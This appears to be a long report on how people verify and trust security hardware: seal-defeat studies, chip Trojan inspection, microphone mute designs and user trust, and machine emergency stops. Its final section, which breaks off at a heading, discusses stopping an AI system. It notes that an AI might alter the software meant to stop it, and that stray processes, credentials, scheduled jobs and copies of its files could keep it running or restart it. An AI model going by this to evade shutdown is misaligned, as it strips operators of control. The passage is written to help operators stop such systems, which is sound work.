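The US standard FIPS 140-3 (2019) sets four security levels for cryptographic modules, the chips and boxes that store keys and encrypt data. Each level adds to the physical protection of the one below.

| Level | Main physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components; no specific protection against tampering |
| 2 | An opaque covering, with tamper-evident coatings or seals, or locks that resist picking |
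| 3 | A strong enclosure or hard coating; circuitry that erases keys when someone opens a cover; individually identifiable seals, if the module has any; protection against, or testing for, extreme temperatures and voltages |
| 4 | Protection on all sides that detects and responds to attempts to get in; active protection against extreme temperatures and voltages; defences against faults that an attacker causes deliberately |

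The level applies only to the module. A speaker could contain a Level 3 security chip and still have a mute switch that anyone with a screwdriver and a soldering iron can bypass. The certificate covers only the version that the laboratory tested. At Level 2, much of the protection depends on someone inspecting the seals.

### How quickly people defeat seals

Roger Johnston led a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, that spent years testing seals. The team counted a seal as defeated if someone could open it and then reseal it, with the original or a counterfeit, without being detected. The laboratory's *Tamper Indicating Seals* (2006) describes defeating seals in this sense as "mostly about fooling people, not beating hardware".

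Johnston and Garcia reported in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* that their team had learned to defeat all 94 seals it studied, most of them in widespread use. According to a Los Alamos National Laboratory press release on one of the team's early studies, defeating a seal took between three seconds and two hours, with an average of four minutes. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002) assessed another 198 seals more thoroughly in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*.

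The team later summarised its results for 244 seal designs. One person using low-tech methods needed a median of 43 seconds and a mean of 1.4 minutes to defeat a seal. The median cost of tools and supplies was $5, and repeating an attack typically cost 9 cents. About 19% of these seals played some part in nuclear safeguards. Expensive seals were hardly better than cheap ones. Each extra dollar in price was associated with about a quarter of a second more attack time, and price explained only about 1% of the variation in attack time. More advanced technology made little difference either.

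These tests are old, and some newer seals may be better. The times presumably leave out the work of devising and practising an attack, but, as with the attack on the ThinkPad's camera, an attacker does that work only once for each type of seal.

### Voting machines in New Jersey

In 2004 Andrew Appel, a computer scientist at Princeton University, watched poll workers in New Jersey close a polling place and saw plastic strap seals on the cartridges that held the votes. The workers were supposed to write each seal's serial number on an official report. A colleague later obtained dozens of these reports through an open-records request, and about half the time the number was missing, according to Princeton CITP's *Seals on NJ voting machines, 2004-2008*. Without the number, nobody could tell whether the strap on a cartridge was the original.

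After Appel reported to a court on the weaknesses of New Jersey's voting machines, the judge asked the state how it would protect them. The state answered that it would use more seals, and for the November 2008 election officials added three pieces of tape, a wire seal and a cap over a screw, as Princeton CITP's *Seals on NJ voting machines, October-December 2008* describes. Johnston and Garcia had already called all these types of seal easy to defeat. Appel had no practical experience defeating seals, but he learned to get past every one after about a day of experiments in a basement workshop, according to an account on Freedom to Tinker.

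Princeton CITP's *Unpeeling the mystique of tamper-indicating seals* recounts how Avi Rubin, another computer scientist, tested tamper-evident tape. With "great effort and concentration", he could tell tape that had been peeled off from tape that nobody had touched. But the election judges he watched did not look nearly that closely, so they would probably have missed the evidence of tampering.

Appel, in *Security Seals on Voting Machines*, concludes that a seal's effectiveness depends on the procedure for applying and inspecting it. A better seal would therefore have done little for the cartridges with no recorded number. Appel (2011), in *Why seals can't secure elections*, argues that the procedures should be public and that witnesses from the political parties should be able to train in spotting tampering with the particular seals in use. Appel was not sure this was practical and knew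 of nowhere that had tried it. Most smart speaker owners are less able to spot tampering than those witnesses would be, because they have never seen the inside of an intact speaker.

### How much a sample can find

Inspectors can rarely examine every device, so they check a sample. Suppose someone has altered 10 of 1,000 sealed units and inspectors choose 200 at random. Each altered unit has an 80% chance of escaping the sample, so the chance that all ten escape is about 0.8^10, or 11%. If inspectors recognize every altered unit they examine, they have about an 89% chance of finding at least one.

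If inspectors spot only half of the altered units they examine, each altered unit has a 10% chance of being both sampled and detected, and the chance of finding at least one falls to about 65%. To get back to 89%, they would have to examine about 400 units. Better training might well be cheaper than doubling the number of inspections.

This calculation assumes that inspectors miss units independently, which may overstate the chance of detection. An attacker who has found a way to reseal a case will probably use it on all ten. If the method has a 50% chance of fooling the inspectors every time and otherwise never fools them, the chance of finding any tampering is only about 45%.

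Inspectors can also raise false alarms. A sample of 200 devices contains two altered units on average, and inspectors who spot half of them find one. If they wrongly suspect 2% of the sound units, they also flag about four of those. Somebody then has to open all five devices to learn which suspicion was right, and may start to dismiss the warnings.

Sampling works best when many devices have been altered. If an attacker has altered only one unit in a batch of 1,000, perhaps one on its way to a particular journalist, even perfect inspection of 200 units has only a 20% chance of finding it. *Summary of Common Security Mistakes* (Johnston and Warner, 2011) lists the failure to take apart and inspect enough voting machines before and after elections. It specifies that inspecting means more than testing, since an altered machine can behave normally in a test.

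### Diagrams, teardowns and laboratories

An inspector checking a device needs a description to compare it with, such as the circuit diagrams that Purism and Home Assistant publish. These diagrams apply to every unit of a model, but they show only how the units were designed, not how each one was built.

A teardown, like that of the Echo Flex, shows what the maker built, but only in one unit of one hardware revision. Makers often replace a component during production without changing the product's name. Andrew Huang once investigated a faulty batch of memory cards by dissolving the packaging of cards labeled with the same brand and capacity. The chips inside varied widely, according to *Infra-Red, In Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* on his blog, so opening only one card would have revealed little about the others.

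A laboratory assessment is a more systematic teardown. The laboratory has better equipment and more time than most hobbyists, and the maker may provide diagrams that are not public. If the laboratory publishes its report, as NCC Group did in 2021 for Google's Nest Mini speaker, many owners can rely on a single examination. Such a report covers only the units and revision that the laboratory received. Readers also have to trust the laboratory's choice of tests, and if the maker paid for the work or supplied the samples, they have to trust that this did not affect the result.

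### Detecting a live microphone from outside

None of these checks can show whether a particular laptop's microphone is on at a given moment. *TickTock* (Ramesh, Hadi and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to find out without opening the case. A digital microphone needs a clock signal, typically one to five million pulses per second, and even malware with kernel privileges cannot record through the microphone without it. The cables and connectors that carry this signal leak a weak electromagnetic field, which a probe held against the case can detect.

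Someone has to calibrate TickTock for each laptop model by scanning near the microphone, first while it is on and then while it is off, and looking for a frequency that appears only in the first scan. Another scan finds where the signal is strongest, which may be a patch only a few centimetres across. Clock signals also produce harmonics, which are signals at multiples of the main frequency. TickTock looks for several harmonics together, which helps to distinguish the clock from other electrical noise. In more than 60% of successful readings, the main frequency itself was too weak to detect.

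The method worked on 27 of 30 laptops. On those 27, it recognised a live microphone in 99.6% of readings and gave no false alarms while the laptops were idle. A reading took about half a second. The three failures were all Apple MacBooks, whose aluminium cases and short cables probably block most of the leak. The researchers tried ten more MacBooks with stronger equipment and still could not detect the clock consistently.

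TickTock performed much worse when a laptop played sound. On 20 of the 27 laptops, using the loudspeaker started the same clock, probably because the microphone and loudspeaker share it. With sound playing and the microphone off, TickTock wrongly reported a live microphone about 74% of the time on average across all 27 laptops. The six laptops released in 2019 or later did better, with false alarms in about 17% of readings. An older version of Linux caused a similar problem on two laptops by leaving the clock running all the time. A user could pause the music before taking a reading, but false alarms during videos would make the detector hard to leave in place all day.

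The researchers also tested 40 phones, tablets, webcams and smart speakers, and found a usable signal on 21. Some of the others had analogue microphones, which need no clock. Of the eight smart speakers, two stopped the clock when muted, four kept a similar signal running, and two gave no usable signal. The Nest Mini was one of the last two, so its owner would have to rely on a laboratory or a teardown.

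Ramesh and colleagues think that the four speakers with a running clock probably mute in software. This is plausible, but a running clock doesn't prove it, because a speaker might cut the microphone's power and leave the clock on, and the probe would pick up the same signal. A missing clock is more informative, as long as the method has worked on that model before. The method also cannot show whether a program keeps or discards the sound, so an app that samples the microphone while muted, as Webex did, should look the same as one that is recording.

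The prototype was a stack of equipment beside the laptop, including a $140 radio receiver, though the researchers hoped to shrink it to the size of a USB stick. Its advantage over a teardown is that it can check the user's own device as often as the user likes. It does not address physically altered devices, and could miss an extra microphone that has a different clock or no clock.

### Comparing a chip with its design

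A teardown usually stops at the chips, and the inspector assumes that each chip contains what its designer intended. Many chip companies send their designs to outside factories, where somebody could add or change a few logic cells, the small blocks of transistors that make up a circuit. A malicious change like this, called a hardware Trojan, might leak a key or let an attacker disable the chip, and no software update can remove it.

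*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, tested whether an inspector could find such changes. Thorben Moos had designed four chips for a doctorate and had them manufactured. Nobody could alter the finished chips, so Moos altered the design files instead (Ruhr University Bochum, *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, 2023). The other researchers then compared the chips with the altered files, without knowing what Moos had changed or where. Each chip had ten discrepancies. Four made it look as if a cell had been added where the design showed only filler, and six made it look as if one cell had been replaced by another.

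The inspectors ground and etched away the back of each chip, took thousands of pictures with an electron microscope, and used software to compare every cell with the plan. The sizes in the table refer to generations of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean smaller features.

| Chip | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
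| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | about 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | about 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | about 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | about 36 hours |

The inspectors found 37 of the 40 changes, with 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, few enough for a person to check each by eye. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms. All three misses were on the chip with the smallest features, where a single hair can hide a whole row of cells.

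The examination destroys the chip. If someone altered the design before manufacture, every chip from that production run should contain the change, and examining one may be enough to find it. If someone swapped a few finished chips for altered ones, the same arithmetic applies as for the 1,000 sealed units, and the inspector cannot use the chips that passed. The imaged area on the smallest chip was only about one square millimetre. At the same speed, one microscope would need more than three years to cover a data-centre GPU of 800 square millimetres, and current GPUs have much smaller features. Microscopes designed for imaging chips would presumably be faster.

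### Changes that look like the original

Moos's changes were at random positions, but a real attacker would choose replacements that look like the originals. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same images to see how much this matters and whether the three misses were due to poor images or to the cells themselves.

The method uses the pattern of vias, the tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots in the pictures. The researchers averaged up to 50 examples of each type of cell to reduce noise, then compared cells that had the same width but different functions. All four chips contained pairs that looked identical or nearly identical, usually cells with opposite outputs. On the 28 nm chip, five pairs had matching via patterns, so an inspector relying on those patterns could not tell the paired cells apart even with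 a sharper picture of the same layer.

The new method found all 24 of Moos's replaced cells, including the three that the earlier inspectors had missed. It produced fewer false alarms than the older method on the 90 nm and 28 nm chips and slightly more on the 40 nm chip. On the 65 nm chip it produced more than 5,000, compared with six for the older method, because it misidentified bright flaws in the images as vias. The researchers therefore recommend using the two methods together.

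Dorschel and colleagues modified the design of a small open-source processor to show what an attacker could do with matching cells. Swapping two or three cells was enough to make the processor treat every program as fully privileged, which would defeat any protection that depends on the kernel. They tested this only in simulation, not on a manufactured chip. Such a crude change would become noticeable as soon as an ordinary program tried something that the processor should forbid. A subtler change would need more cells, which would give an inspector more to find.

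A designer can leave the lookalike cells out of the chip so that a swapped cell would stand out. Excluding the nine affected types from the 28 nm design increased its area by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. But the designer has to do this before manufacture, and an owner cannot tell from the outside whether it was done. Even without lookalike cells, someone who controls the factory could treat the silicon differently without changing the visible layout. Inspectors can sometimes detect this with special microscopy, but checking a whole chip this way would be expensive.

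### Infrared inspection at home

An electron microscope also requires the owner to give up the chip. Even if a distant laboratory examines a device without damaging it, the device could be tampered with on the way back. Huang (2023) therefore developed a method that owners can use on a chip in a finished product. Silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at a wavelength of around 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres, and ordinary camera sensors can detect some light in that range. An owner who removes the infrared filter from a $180 inspection camera and uses a suitable lamp can look through the back of a chip and see the metal layers closest to the transistors.

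The chip's back has to be free of plastic covering, as it is in many phones. The wavelength of the light limits the detail to about a thousandth of a millimetre, which is slightly larger than a logic gate on a 28 nm chip. The camera can therefore show large blocks, such as memory, but not a few swapped gates. Huang suggests building a self-test into the chip to check for small changes, and using the camera to check for the extra circuitry that a Trojan would need to fake the test's result. The designer has to make the test complex enough that faking it would take a visible amount of circuitry.

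Huang has since applied the idea to the Baochip-1x, a 22 nm chip that is packaged to allow infrared inspection and whose design source is largely public. Malicious code could hide in memory that is absent from the design source and responds only to a secret sequence of commands. A few extra kilobytes would not noticeably change the chip's size or power use, and software could not realistically find them. But even the smallest block of memory is much larger than the finest detail visible in an infrared image. bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026) shows how an owner can count the blocks and compare them with the source code.

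Someone inside the factory might still add a row to an existing block. Huang thinks an infrared scan would probably reveal this at 22 nm but cannot rule out a very clever design. This is an engineer's judgement, without a blind test like the one in Bochum to measure how many changes an owner would miss. Huang estimates that inspection reduces the space for hidden memory from several kilobytes to at most a few dozen bytes. That is enough to store a copy of a cryptographic key, but the attacker would also have to hide the circuitry that writes it there.

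## What people notice, understand and trust

Few owners will trace a circuit or scan a chip, so most judge whether a microphone is off by what they can see and what they think of the device's maker. Weinshel, Agarwal and Bauer (2025) surveyed 489 people about privacy features and found that a hardware mute raised trust more than any other feature. The maker's brand had no significant effect. People were also willing to use software features they did not trust.

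Someone answering a survey can take the description of a hardware mute as true, but a speaker's owner sees only a button and cannot tell from its appearance how it works.

### Sure of "on", unsure of "off"

Ahmad, Farzan and colleagues (2020), in *Tangible Privacy*, interviewed 19 people who had never owned a Nest Cam security camera or an Amazon Echo Show. They wanted to know what these devices convey to bystanders, such as guests in someone else's home. They recruited participants in and around a university with advertisements that did not mention privacy, so these people were less likely than participants in many similar studies to have signed up because they were worried about it. Most were aged 18 to 24.

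The interviewers let participants handle both devices and asked them to work out whether each was on or off. Participants recognised "on" with confidence but were much less sure about "off". Many assumed there was a standby state in which a device looks off but may still be listening. One pointed out that a blank screen on the Echo Show proves little, and another thought it might still record pictures while its sound was muted. These suspicions were reasonable, since some iPhones transmit after shutdown.

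Participants read the lights like traffic signals, with green for recording and red for stopped. This works for a muted Echo, which glows red, but it would have misled them about the Nest Cam. A red light on that camera meant the light was faulty, and the camera might still be working normally. If the light was off, the camera could be off too, or its owner could have disabled the light in the settings, an option Google later removed.

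Some participants proposed feeling whether the device was warm. Warmth shows that the electronics have power, but a speaker with its microphones disconnected would probably be warm too, because the rest of it would still be running.

The participants had the devices in front of them and an interviewer asking about them. The researchers acknowledge that in ordinary life a guest may not notice a camera at all. Earlier research they cite found that people can miss indicator lights when they are busy with something else. The interviews therefore show how people interpret a light once they have seen it, which is probably easier than noticing it.

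Ahmad and colleagues use Altman's theory of privacy to explain why it is so hard to tell whether a device is off. In this theory, people keep adjusting their behaviour until they have about as much privacy as they want. For example, someone who wants to talk privately with a friend can lower their voice and check who is nearby. But there is often no visible sign of whether a microphone is on, so people may believe they have more or less privacy than they do.

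The researchers propose "tangible privacy", meaning controls and signals that people can touch or feel and that leave no doubt about whether a sensor can record. A lens cap meets this standard, but an indicator light does not, because a bystander may still worry that the camera is recording with the light off.

### Six ways to mute a hotel room

A later experiment tested whether such designs change people's opinions. Ahmad, Akter and colleagues (2022), in *Tangible Privacy for Smart Voice Assistants*, asked 261 people in the United States to imagine talking privately with a friend in a hotel room that had a voice assistant. All of them had used voice assistants before. Each person saw one of six designs, which combined two ways of muting the microphone with three ways of showing that it was muted.

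The control was either a sliding switch on the device or a button in a phone app. The sign that it had worked was a message in the app, a light that flashed green or red, or a microphone plug that came out of its socket, under a transparent cover, when the microphone was off.

The switch did better than the app on every measure. It raised usability ratings by about 11 points on a 100-point scale. It also raised people's sense of control by 0.51 and their trust by 0.41, on scales built from five-point answers. These gains are moderate and, with this many participants, very unlikely to be due to chance.

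The type of feedback made no significant difference to usability or to people's sense of control. This counts somewhat against the idea that people need to see the disconnection, because the plug under the transparent cover showed it very plainly. However, participants saw only a virtual prototype and might have responded differently to a physical plug coming out of its socket.

People who scored higher on the researchers' measure of privacy comprehension felt less in control and found the designs less usable. Those who were more confident about managing their own privacy felt more in control. The ratings therefore partly measured the person rather than the device. Answers about trust, reliability and risk were so closely correlated that the researchers mostly reported trust alone, so these questions did not show whether people had a separate view of how reliably each mute worked.

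Ahmad and colleagues note, however, that people who tried the add-on privacy devices in the *PowerCut and Obfuscator* research wanted to use a phone app instead of physical controls. The two results may be compatible, because using a switch on the speaker takes no effort in an imagined hotel room, but in a real house someone has to get up and walk over to it.

### A microphone that runs on an open lid

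Candid Mic, the prototype with a visible gap in its power connection, grew out of interviews with ten people who avoided smart speakers mainly because of privacy. In *Powering for Privacy*, Do, Arora and colleagues (2023) showed them mock-ups of three battery-free microphones, powered by the heat of a finger, by rubbing, or by light that came in when someone opened a cover. One participant worried that a coffee cup might accidentally set off the touch version, and others thought rubbing would be too much work. The researchers chose the cover because it took little effort and made the microphone's state easy to see.

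The result is a small hinged case. Its base holds photodiodes, which turn light into a tiny electric current. The lid holds the microphone and its radio circuit. The wires between the two halves connect at the hinge only when the case is open. Closing the lid disconnects the wires and leaves the photodiodes in the dark. Either change alone would stop the microphone, and the user can see both.

Each photodiode supplies only about 250 billionths of a watt in ordinary room light, far too little for Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Candid Mic instead uses backscatter, reflecting a radio signal from a transmitter elsewhere in the room. Sound changes the microphone's capacitance, its ability to store electric charge. This changes the frequency of a small oscillator, which alters the reflected signal. A receiver then converts the signal back into sound.

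A display in the base shows whether power is flowing. Its film is magenta without power and turns clear when powered, revealing green paper underneath. When the lid closes, a conductive sheet drains the remaining charge so that the film turns magenta again. The display is not quite an interlock because it and the microphone draw power from separate photodiodes, so the display could fail while the microphone still worked. In that case, the open lid would still show that the microphone was on.

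### What the Candid Mic experiment measured

The researchers recruited 16 people with privacy concerns about smart speakers. Each person tried both Candid Mic and an Amazon Echo Dot, in varied order, and rated their confidence that each device's microphone could not hear them when muted. The median rating was 5 for Candid Mic and 2.5 for the Echo Dot. Fourteen people rated Candid Mic higher, one rated the two equally and one rated the Echo Dot higher.

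Only sixteen people took part, but chance is unlikely to explain the result. If people had no real preference, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 1, in either direction, would occur about once in a thousand experiments. The makeup of the sample is a more serious problem than its size, because everyone in it had privacy concerns and people with a background in computer science were overrepresented. People who seldom think about their speaker's microphone might see less difference between the two devices.

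The comparison was also uneven. Participants could see Candid Mic's power connection separate. They watched a video about how to use each device, but nobody told them that Amazon says the Echo has an internal disconnect too. Do and colleagues acknowledge that this may have lowered the Echo's ratings. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish the effect of seeing a disconnect from the effect of knowing that one exists. Telling half the participants about the Echo's disconnect would have helped, although people who distrust Amazon might not have believed the claim.

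The researchers simulated the Candid Mic that participants handled, because the working prototype was too sensitive to its position and to the lighting for people to move it around freely. A hidden microphone, rather than the device itself, recorded each participant's commands. A researcher behind a one-way mirror passed the recordings to Alexa while the lid was open and stopped when it closed. The display ran on a small battery hidden under opaque material.

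Several participants suspected a trick. One could see that the wires were disconnected but thought this might be deceptive. Another said the display would be misleading if it belonged to a circuit unrelated to the microphone. Both were right about the object they were holding, though they were presumably thinking of a dishonest manufacturer. The simulation does not invalidate the result, because the researchers were measuring how the design affects trust. They explained the set-up to everyone afterwards. But the simulation shows that a visible gap in a wire can make people very confident that nothing is listening while a different microphone is in the room.

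People were slightly less confident that Candid Mic would hear them when they wanted it to. Some had experienced delays or no response, and others thought it looked fragile or found the display slow to change. Many liked that they could carry it from room to room, but it can't be used hands-free because someone has to open the lid before speaking.

### Three principles and a cover that closes itself

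In their 2026 paper, Do and colleagues draw three design principles from this work. The first is direct physical manipulation, where people control the sensor through an action whose effect they already understand, such as covering a lens. An electronic filter that removes speech before any processor receives it may protect people well, but it does not meet this principle because most people cannot tell what it does.

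Their second principle is perceptible assurance, which means evidence of a sensor's state that a user can see or feel without having to trust the maker. It requires a sign that people notice and a physical link between the sign and the sensor that makes the sign accurate. The red light on an Amazon speaker may have such a link, if the circuit is as Amazon describes it, but an owner cannot tell by looking at the light.

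The third is that a sensor should turn on only when someone deliberately activates it, and should turn off by itself when they have finished. Candid Mic satisfies only the first half, because the microphone stays on if the user forgets to close the lid.

An earlier prototype, Smart Webcam Cover, is designed for people who forget to cover their webcams. It is a liquid-crystal film that stays in front of a laptop's camera and is opaque unless current flows through it. The user presses a button to clear the film for a video call. When a light sensor detects that the laptop's camera light has gone off, the film turns opaque again.

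The sensor has no electrical connection to the laptop, so malware cannot send it commands. In a common type of attack, such as the iSight attack, malware turns on the camera while keeping its light off. The cover then behaves as if the camera were off, and the camera sees only the opaque film. Malware could still keep both the camera and its light on after a call ends. The film would then presumably stay clear, but the user could notice the light.

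In an experiment with 20 people who already covered their webcams, participants trusted the automatic cover more than manual ones. "Trust" meant believing that the camera would be covered whenever they wanted it to be. People doubted that they would remember to put tape back over the camera, so the prototype seems to have gained much of its advantage by relying less on the user.

The team applied the same principles to a prototype contactless card with a cut in its antenna. Pressing the card pushes red conductive liquid into the gap, which makes the card readable. When the owner lets go, trapped air pushes the liquid back. Seventeen participants trusted this card more than an ordinary one, even one in a metal-lined wallet.

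All three experiments favoured the new design, but the people who ran them had built the prototypes. Participants may have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for. The sessions were also short, so they cannot show whether people would still trust a cover or a hinge after a year of wear.

### When trust and protection come apart

The experiments measured how much people trusted a device. Whether the device deserves that trust depends on its wiring, its code and the people who can change them. A design can raise trust without making the device any safer.

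People trust some of these protections too much and others too little. The forum users who thought nobody could disable the iSight's light were wrong. The Echo Flex's mute button does seem to disconnect the microphone, yet many people doubt that such buttons work. Do and colleagues heard this doubt from their first ten interviewees, one of whom asked, "how do I know it's actually muted?"

Someone who distrusts a working mute may unplug the speaker and wait for it to restart, or go without a speaker. If they instead trust a mute that doesn't work, they may say things near the microphone that they would otherwise have kept private, and may never find out that the mute failed. So making a weak control more convincing seems worse than leaving a strong one looking ordinary.

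A dishonest maker could exploit the principles that make Candid Mic persuasive. In their 2026 paper, Do and colleagues warn of "privacy theater", in which a dramatic physical action gives an impression of safety but provides little. Their example is a version of Candid Mic that shows the user the same gap in the wires but has a hidden capacitor, which stores enough energy to keep the microphone running after the lid closes.

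One suggestion is to sell speakers without microphones and let customers buy a microphone from another company that has nothing to gain from their recordings. This would give people a better reason to trust the microphone, but they would still have to trust its maker, and someone would still have to inspect it. Buying the two separately would also be less convenient than buying one device that works out of the box.

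Explanations could help people distrust the right things, but they have limits. Several participants in the Candid Mic experiment said that if they distrusted a manufacturer, inspecting the microphone would not change their minds. This is sensible for someone who cannot trace a circuit, because they would have to take the manufacturer's explanation on trust too.

Surveys and experiments of this kind cannot establish whether a particular mute works, and they can show that people misjudge it only if researchers already know how it behaves. Yang and colleagues came close to this with video-call apps when they asked people what muted apps could do and then traced the audio. A similar study of speakers might give people several models whose circuits a laboratory had examined, some with a real disconnect and some without. If people trusted both kinds equally, the visible design would not be helping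 them tell the two apart.

### What people do at home

In *Alexa, Are You Listening?* (2018), Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub studied 17 people who used smart speakers and 17 who did not. The users rarely pressed the mute button or looked at the records of what the speaker had heard. They found these controls cumbersome and poorly suited to what they wanted to control.

Most of these users had few privacy concerns. Some thought they were too uninteresting for anyone to listen to, and others thought a company would find it impractical to collect and store so much audio. Lau and colleagues consider these views an incomplete understanding of the risks. People who believe nobody would bother to listen have little reason to press a mute button, even if its circuit works well.

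Other owners do more than press the button. The Saudi households in *Unplug, Mute, Avoid* sometimes unplugged the speaker or kept away from it. In other studies that Do and colleagues review, people covered their speakers with things such as towels, but could not tell how much sound still got through. The interview study by Ahmad and colleagues cites research on similar behavior among people who wore cameras that recorded their daily lives. Some took the camera off before entering a bathroom because they did not trust the software to pause it.

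Habits such as unplugging a speaker are better evidence of distrust than a questionnaire rating, because they take some effort. They do not show how common the distrust is, because researchers often hear about them in small interview studies, and people with an interesting precaution to describe may be more willing to take part.

Few people use software controls either. The hotel study by Ahmad and colleagues cites a survey in which almost half of the respondents did not know that voice assistants store recordings in the cloud. Even fewer had ever deleted any. Hardly anyone used Amazon's "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" option, but it was never available to most customers. Low use can mean that people don't care about a control, don't know about it, find it inconvenient or can't get it, so a maker that removes a control because few people use it may be misreading the reason.

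Awareness also varies with the type of device. NIST (2025) surveyed 401 Americans with smart-home devices in five categories. Respondents considered voice assistants the most problematic and were most confident about thermostats and security devices. Concern about voice assistants is understandable because they are built to listen, but home security devices often have cameras and microphones too, so confidence in that whole category may be misplaced.

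### Whether trust predicts what people buy

Participants interviewed for *User Perceptions of Smart Home IoT Privacy* (2018) said they bought devices they trusted. All of them said they had done significant research before buying, and they had relied on online reviews and brand reputation. None had checked whether the companies protected their data. Many also trusted established appliance and lighting makers that had little experience with internet-connected devices.

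The survey by Weinshel and colleagues found no significant effect of brand, which seems to conflict with this result, but the two studies measured different things. A buyer may choose a well-known company because its products last and work well, and still trust its mute button no more than any other company's. People may also overstate to an interviewer how carefully they shopped. Brand may have had an effect that the survey did not detect.

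Trust can also follow a purchase instead of causing it. Lau and colleagues found that users trusted speaker companies mainly because they had to in order to use a speaker, and that users hoped protecting privacy was in the company's interest. Someone who already owns a speaker has a motive to believe it is safe, since the alternative is to feel uneasy or get rid of it. Higher trust among owners than non-owners would therefore not show that trust had persuaded them to buy.

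Distrust also does not necessarily stop people from using something. The respondents who would use software features they did not trust may have reasoned that a doubtful control is better than none, especially if using it has no downside. That reasoning is often correct. For example, an app's mute button may be worth pressing even if the user suspects that the app still reads the sound, because it stops the other people in the meeting from hearing.

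None of the prototype experiments tracked what people bought or how they behaved at home over several months. Sales data would be more informative. Sonos sells the Era 100 with microphones and the Era 100 SL without them, which is about as clear a choice between convenience and assurance as buyers can find. But some buyers will choose the SL because they have no use for a voice assistant. Researchers could learn more by giving households speakers with different kinds of mute and recording how often people used the mute, if the households consented to the monitoring.

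## Stopping a running AI system

A mute button limits what an AI device can hear, but the AI system behind it keeps running. When an AI moves a robot's arm or runs programs on a company's servers, people may need to stop the system itself. Engineers have been designing such stops for factory machines for decades, because a machine that doesn't stop in time can crush someone.

### Three ways to stop a machine

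IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop, which differ in whether and when they cut power to the actuators (the motors and other parts that produce movement). A category 0 stop cuts this power immediately, which Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial controls, describes as an uncontrolled stop. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine comes to rest, then cuts it. A category 2 stop brings the machine to rest and leaves the power on.

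Cutting the power at once can be dangerous. A heavy saw blade can spin longer without power than if its motor braked it, and other machines drop whatever they are holding. The article *Stop Categories* recommends a mechanical brake where tooling could fall, and a category 2 stop for machinery with devices that need power to stay safe. An electromagnet holding up a steel plate is one such device.

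Most standards don't allow a category 2 stop in an emergency, because a machine that still has power can hurt someone. IEC 60204-1, NFPA 79 (the US standard) and ISO 13850 (the international standard for emergency stops) all limit emergency stops to categories 0 and 1. A Canadian standard also permits category 2.

### What ISO 13850 asks for

An emergency stop must work with a single human action, such as hitting a button, according to Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops*. It counts as a complementary protective measure because it does not keep people away from the hazard, so a factory still needs guards around machine blades.

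iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, which summarises the 2006 edition, lists a red control on a yellow background where practicable, parts that can withstand vibration and dust, and provisions for testing and for preventing accidental use. Releasing the button must not restart the machine. Someone has to start it again as a separate step, which gives people time to check that the danger has passed.

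The standard exempts machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, according to ISO. The same reasoning applies to some harms from AI. If a model has already sent a confidential file to a stranger, stopping the model will not bring the file back.

### When software may do the stopping

An emergency stop can include electronic and programmable components as well as switches and wires, and Eaton, another maker of industrial controls, publishes example circuits that use them. Designers must show that the whole chain, from button to motor, is reliable enough for the risk. The standards EN ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061 grade this reliability as a performance level and a safety integrity level, respectively. At the highest performance level, a dangerous failure should occur less than once in ten million hours of operation.

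Many motor drives now have built-in stopping functions. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* matches "safe torque off" (STO) to category 0. STO prevents the motor from producing torque, or turning force, but the drive's electronics can stay on. Another function, SS1-t, corresponds to category 1 and slows the motor for a set time before removing the torque.

These grades mainly concern accidental faults, such as a worn contact or a programming mistake. Unlike ordinary machinery, an AI system with enough privileges might alter a program that is supposed to stop it. Safety-rated software is therefore a reasonable substitute for wiring only if the AI cannot change it. A separate safety controller that accepts no updates from the robot's main computer would meet this condition much better than a stop function inside the AI's own program.

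### Robots and home devices

Cutting power to a robot's actuators stops it regardless of its software, because a motor can't run without current. If the stop button only sends a request to the computer that runs the AI, the robot stops only if that computer carries out the request. The Sonos One's mute button similarly depends on the speaker's software.

An unpowered robot can still be dangerous. A two-legged robot may fall on the person who stopped it, and an arm without brakes may drop a pan of hot water. A category 1 stop would let the robot sit down or lower the pan first, but a timer outside the AI's control must then cut the power. A robot helping someone out of bed may need brakes that lock its joints when the power goes off, and a manual release so that the person isn't trapped.

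Stopping a robot's motors leaves its cameras and microphones running, unless they share the motors' power supply. To stop those too, the owner has to cut the main power. Unplugging a speaker does this, but a robot that runs on a battery needs a switch between the battery and everything else.

Some home devices act mostly through other devices. Unplugging a speaker won't turn off an oven that its assistant switched on earlier, so the owner has to turn it off at the oven. Unplugging the speaker also may not cancel a routine stored on the company's servers.

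### What has to stop in a data centre

A model in a data centre has no motors, and it may be doing several things at once on different machines. Cutting the power to its chips stops the calculations that produce its output, but an operator also has to deal with the following:

- **Network access.** Programs that the model started on other servers can keep sending and receiving data after the model stops.
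- **Credentials.** A password or access key works for any program that holds it, so the operator has to cancel the key itself.
- **Scheduled jobs.** A task set to run at midnight will run at midnight, and it may start the model again.
- **Copies.** A model is a set of files. Other servers may hold the same files, and other instances of the model may already be running from them.

The order of the shutdown steps also matters. If an operator cuts the chips' power first, programs elsewhere keep running, and the contents of the chips' memory, which might show what the model was doing, are lost. It may be better to pause the model, block its network access and cancel its keys, then save the evidence before cutting the power. This resembles a category 1 stop, which uses power to reach a safe state before removing it. In a fast-moving emergency, the operator may reasonably skip saving the evidence.

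Cutting power to a whole building would stop everything in it, including work unrelated to the problem. Operators are therefore likely to hesitate before doing so, and may use a more selective control instead.

### OpenAI's Control Room

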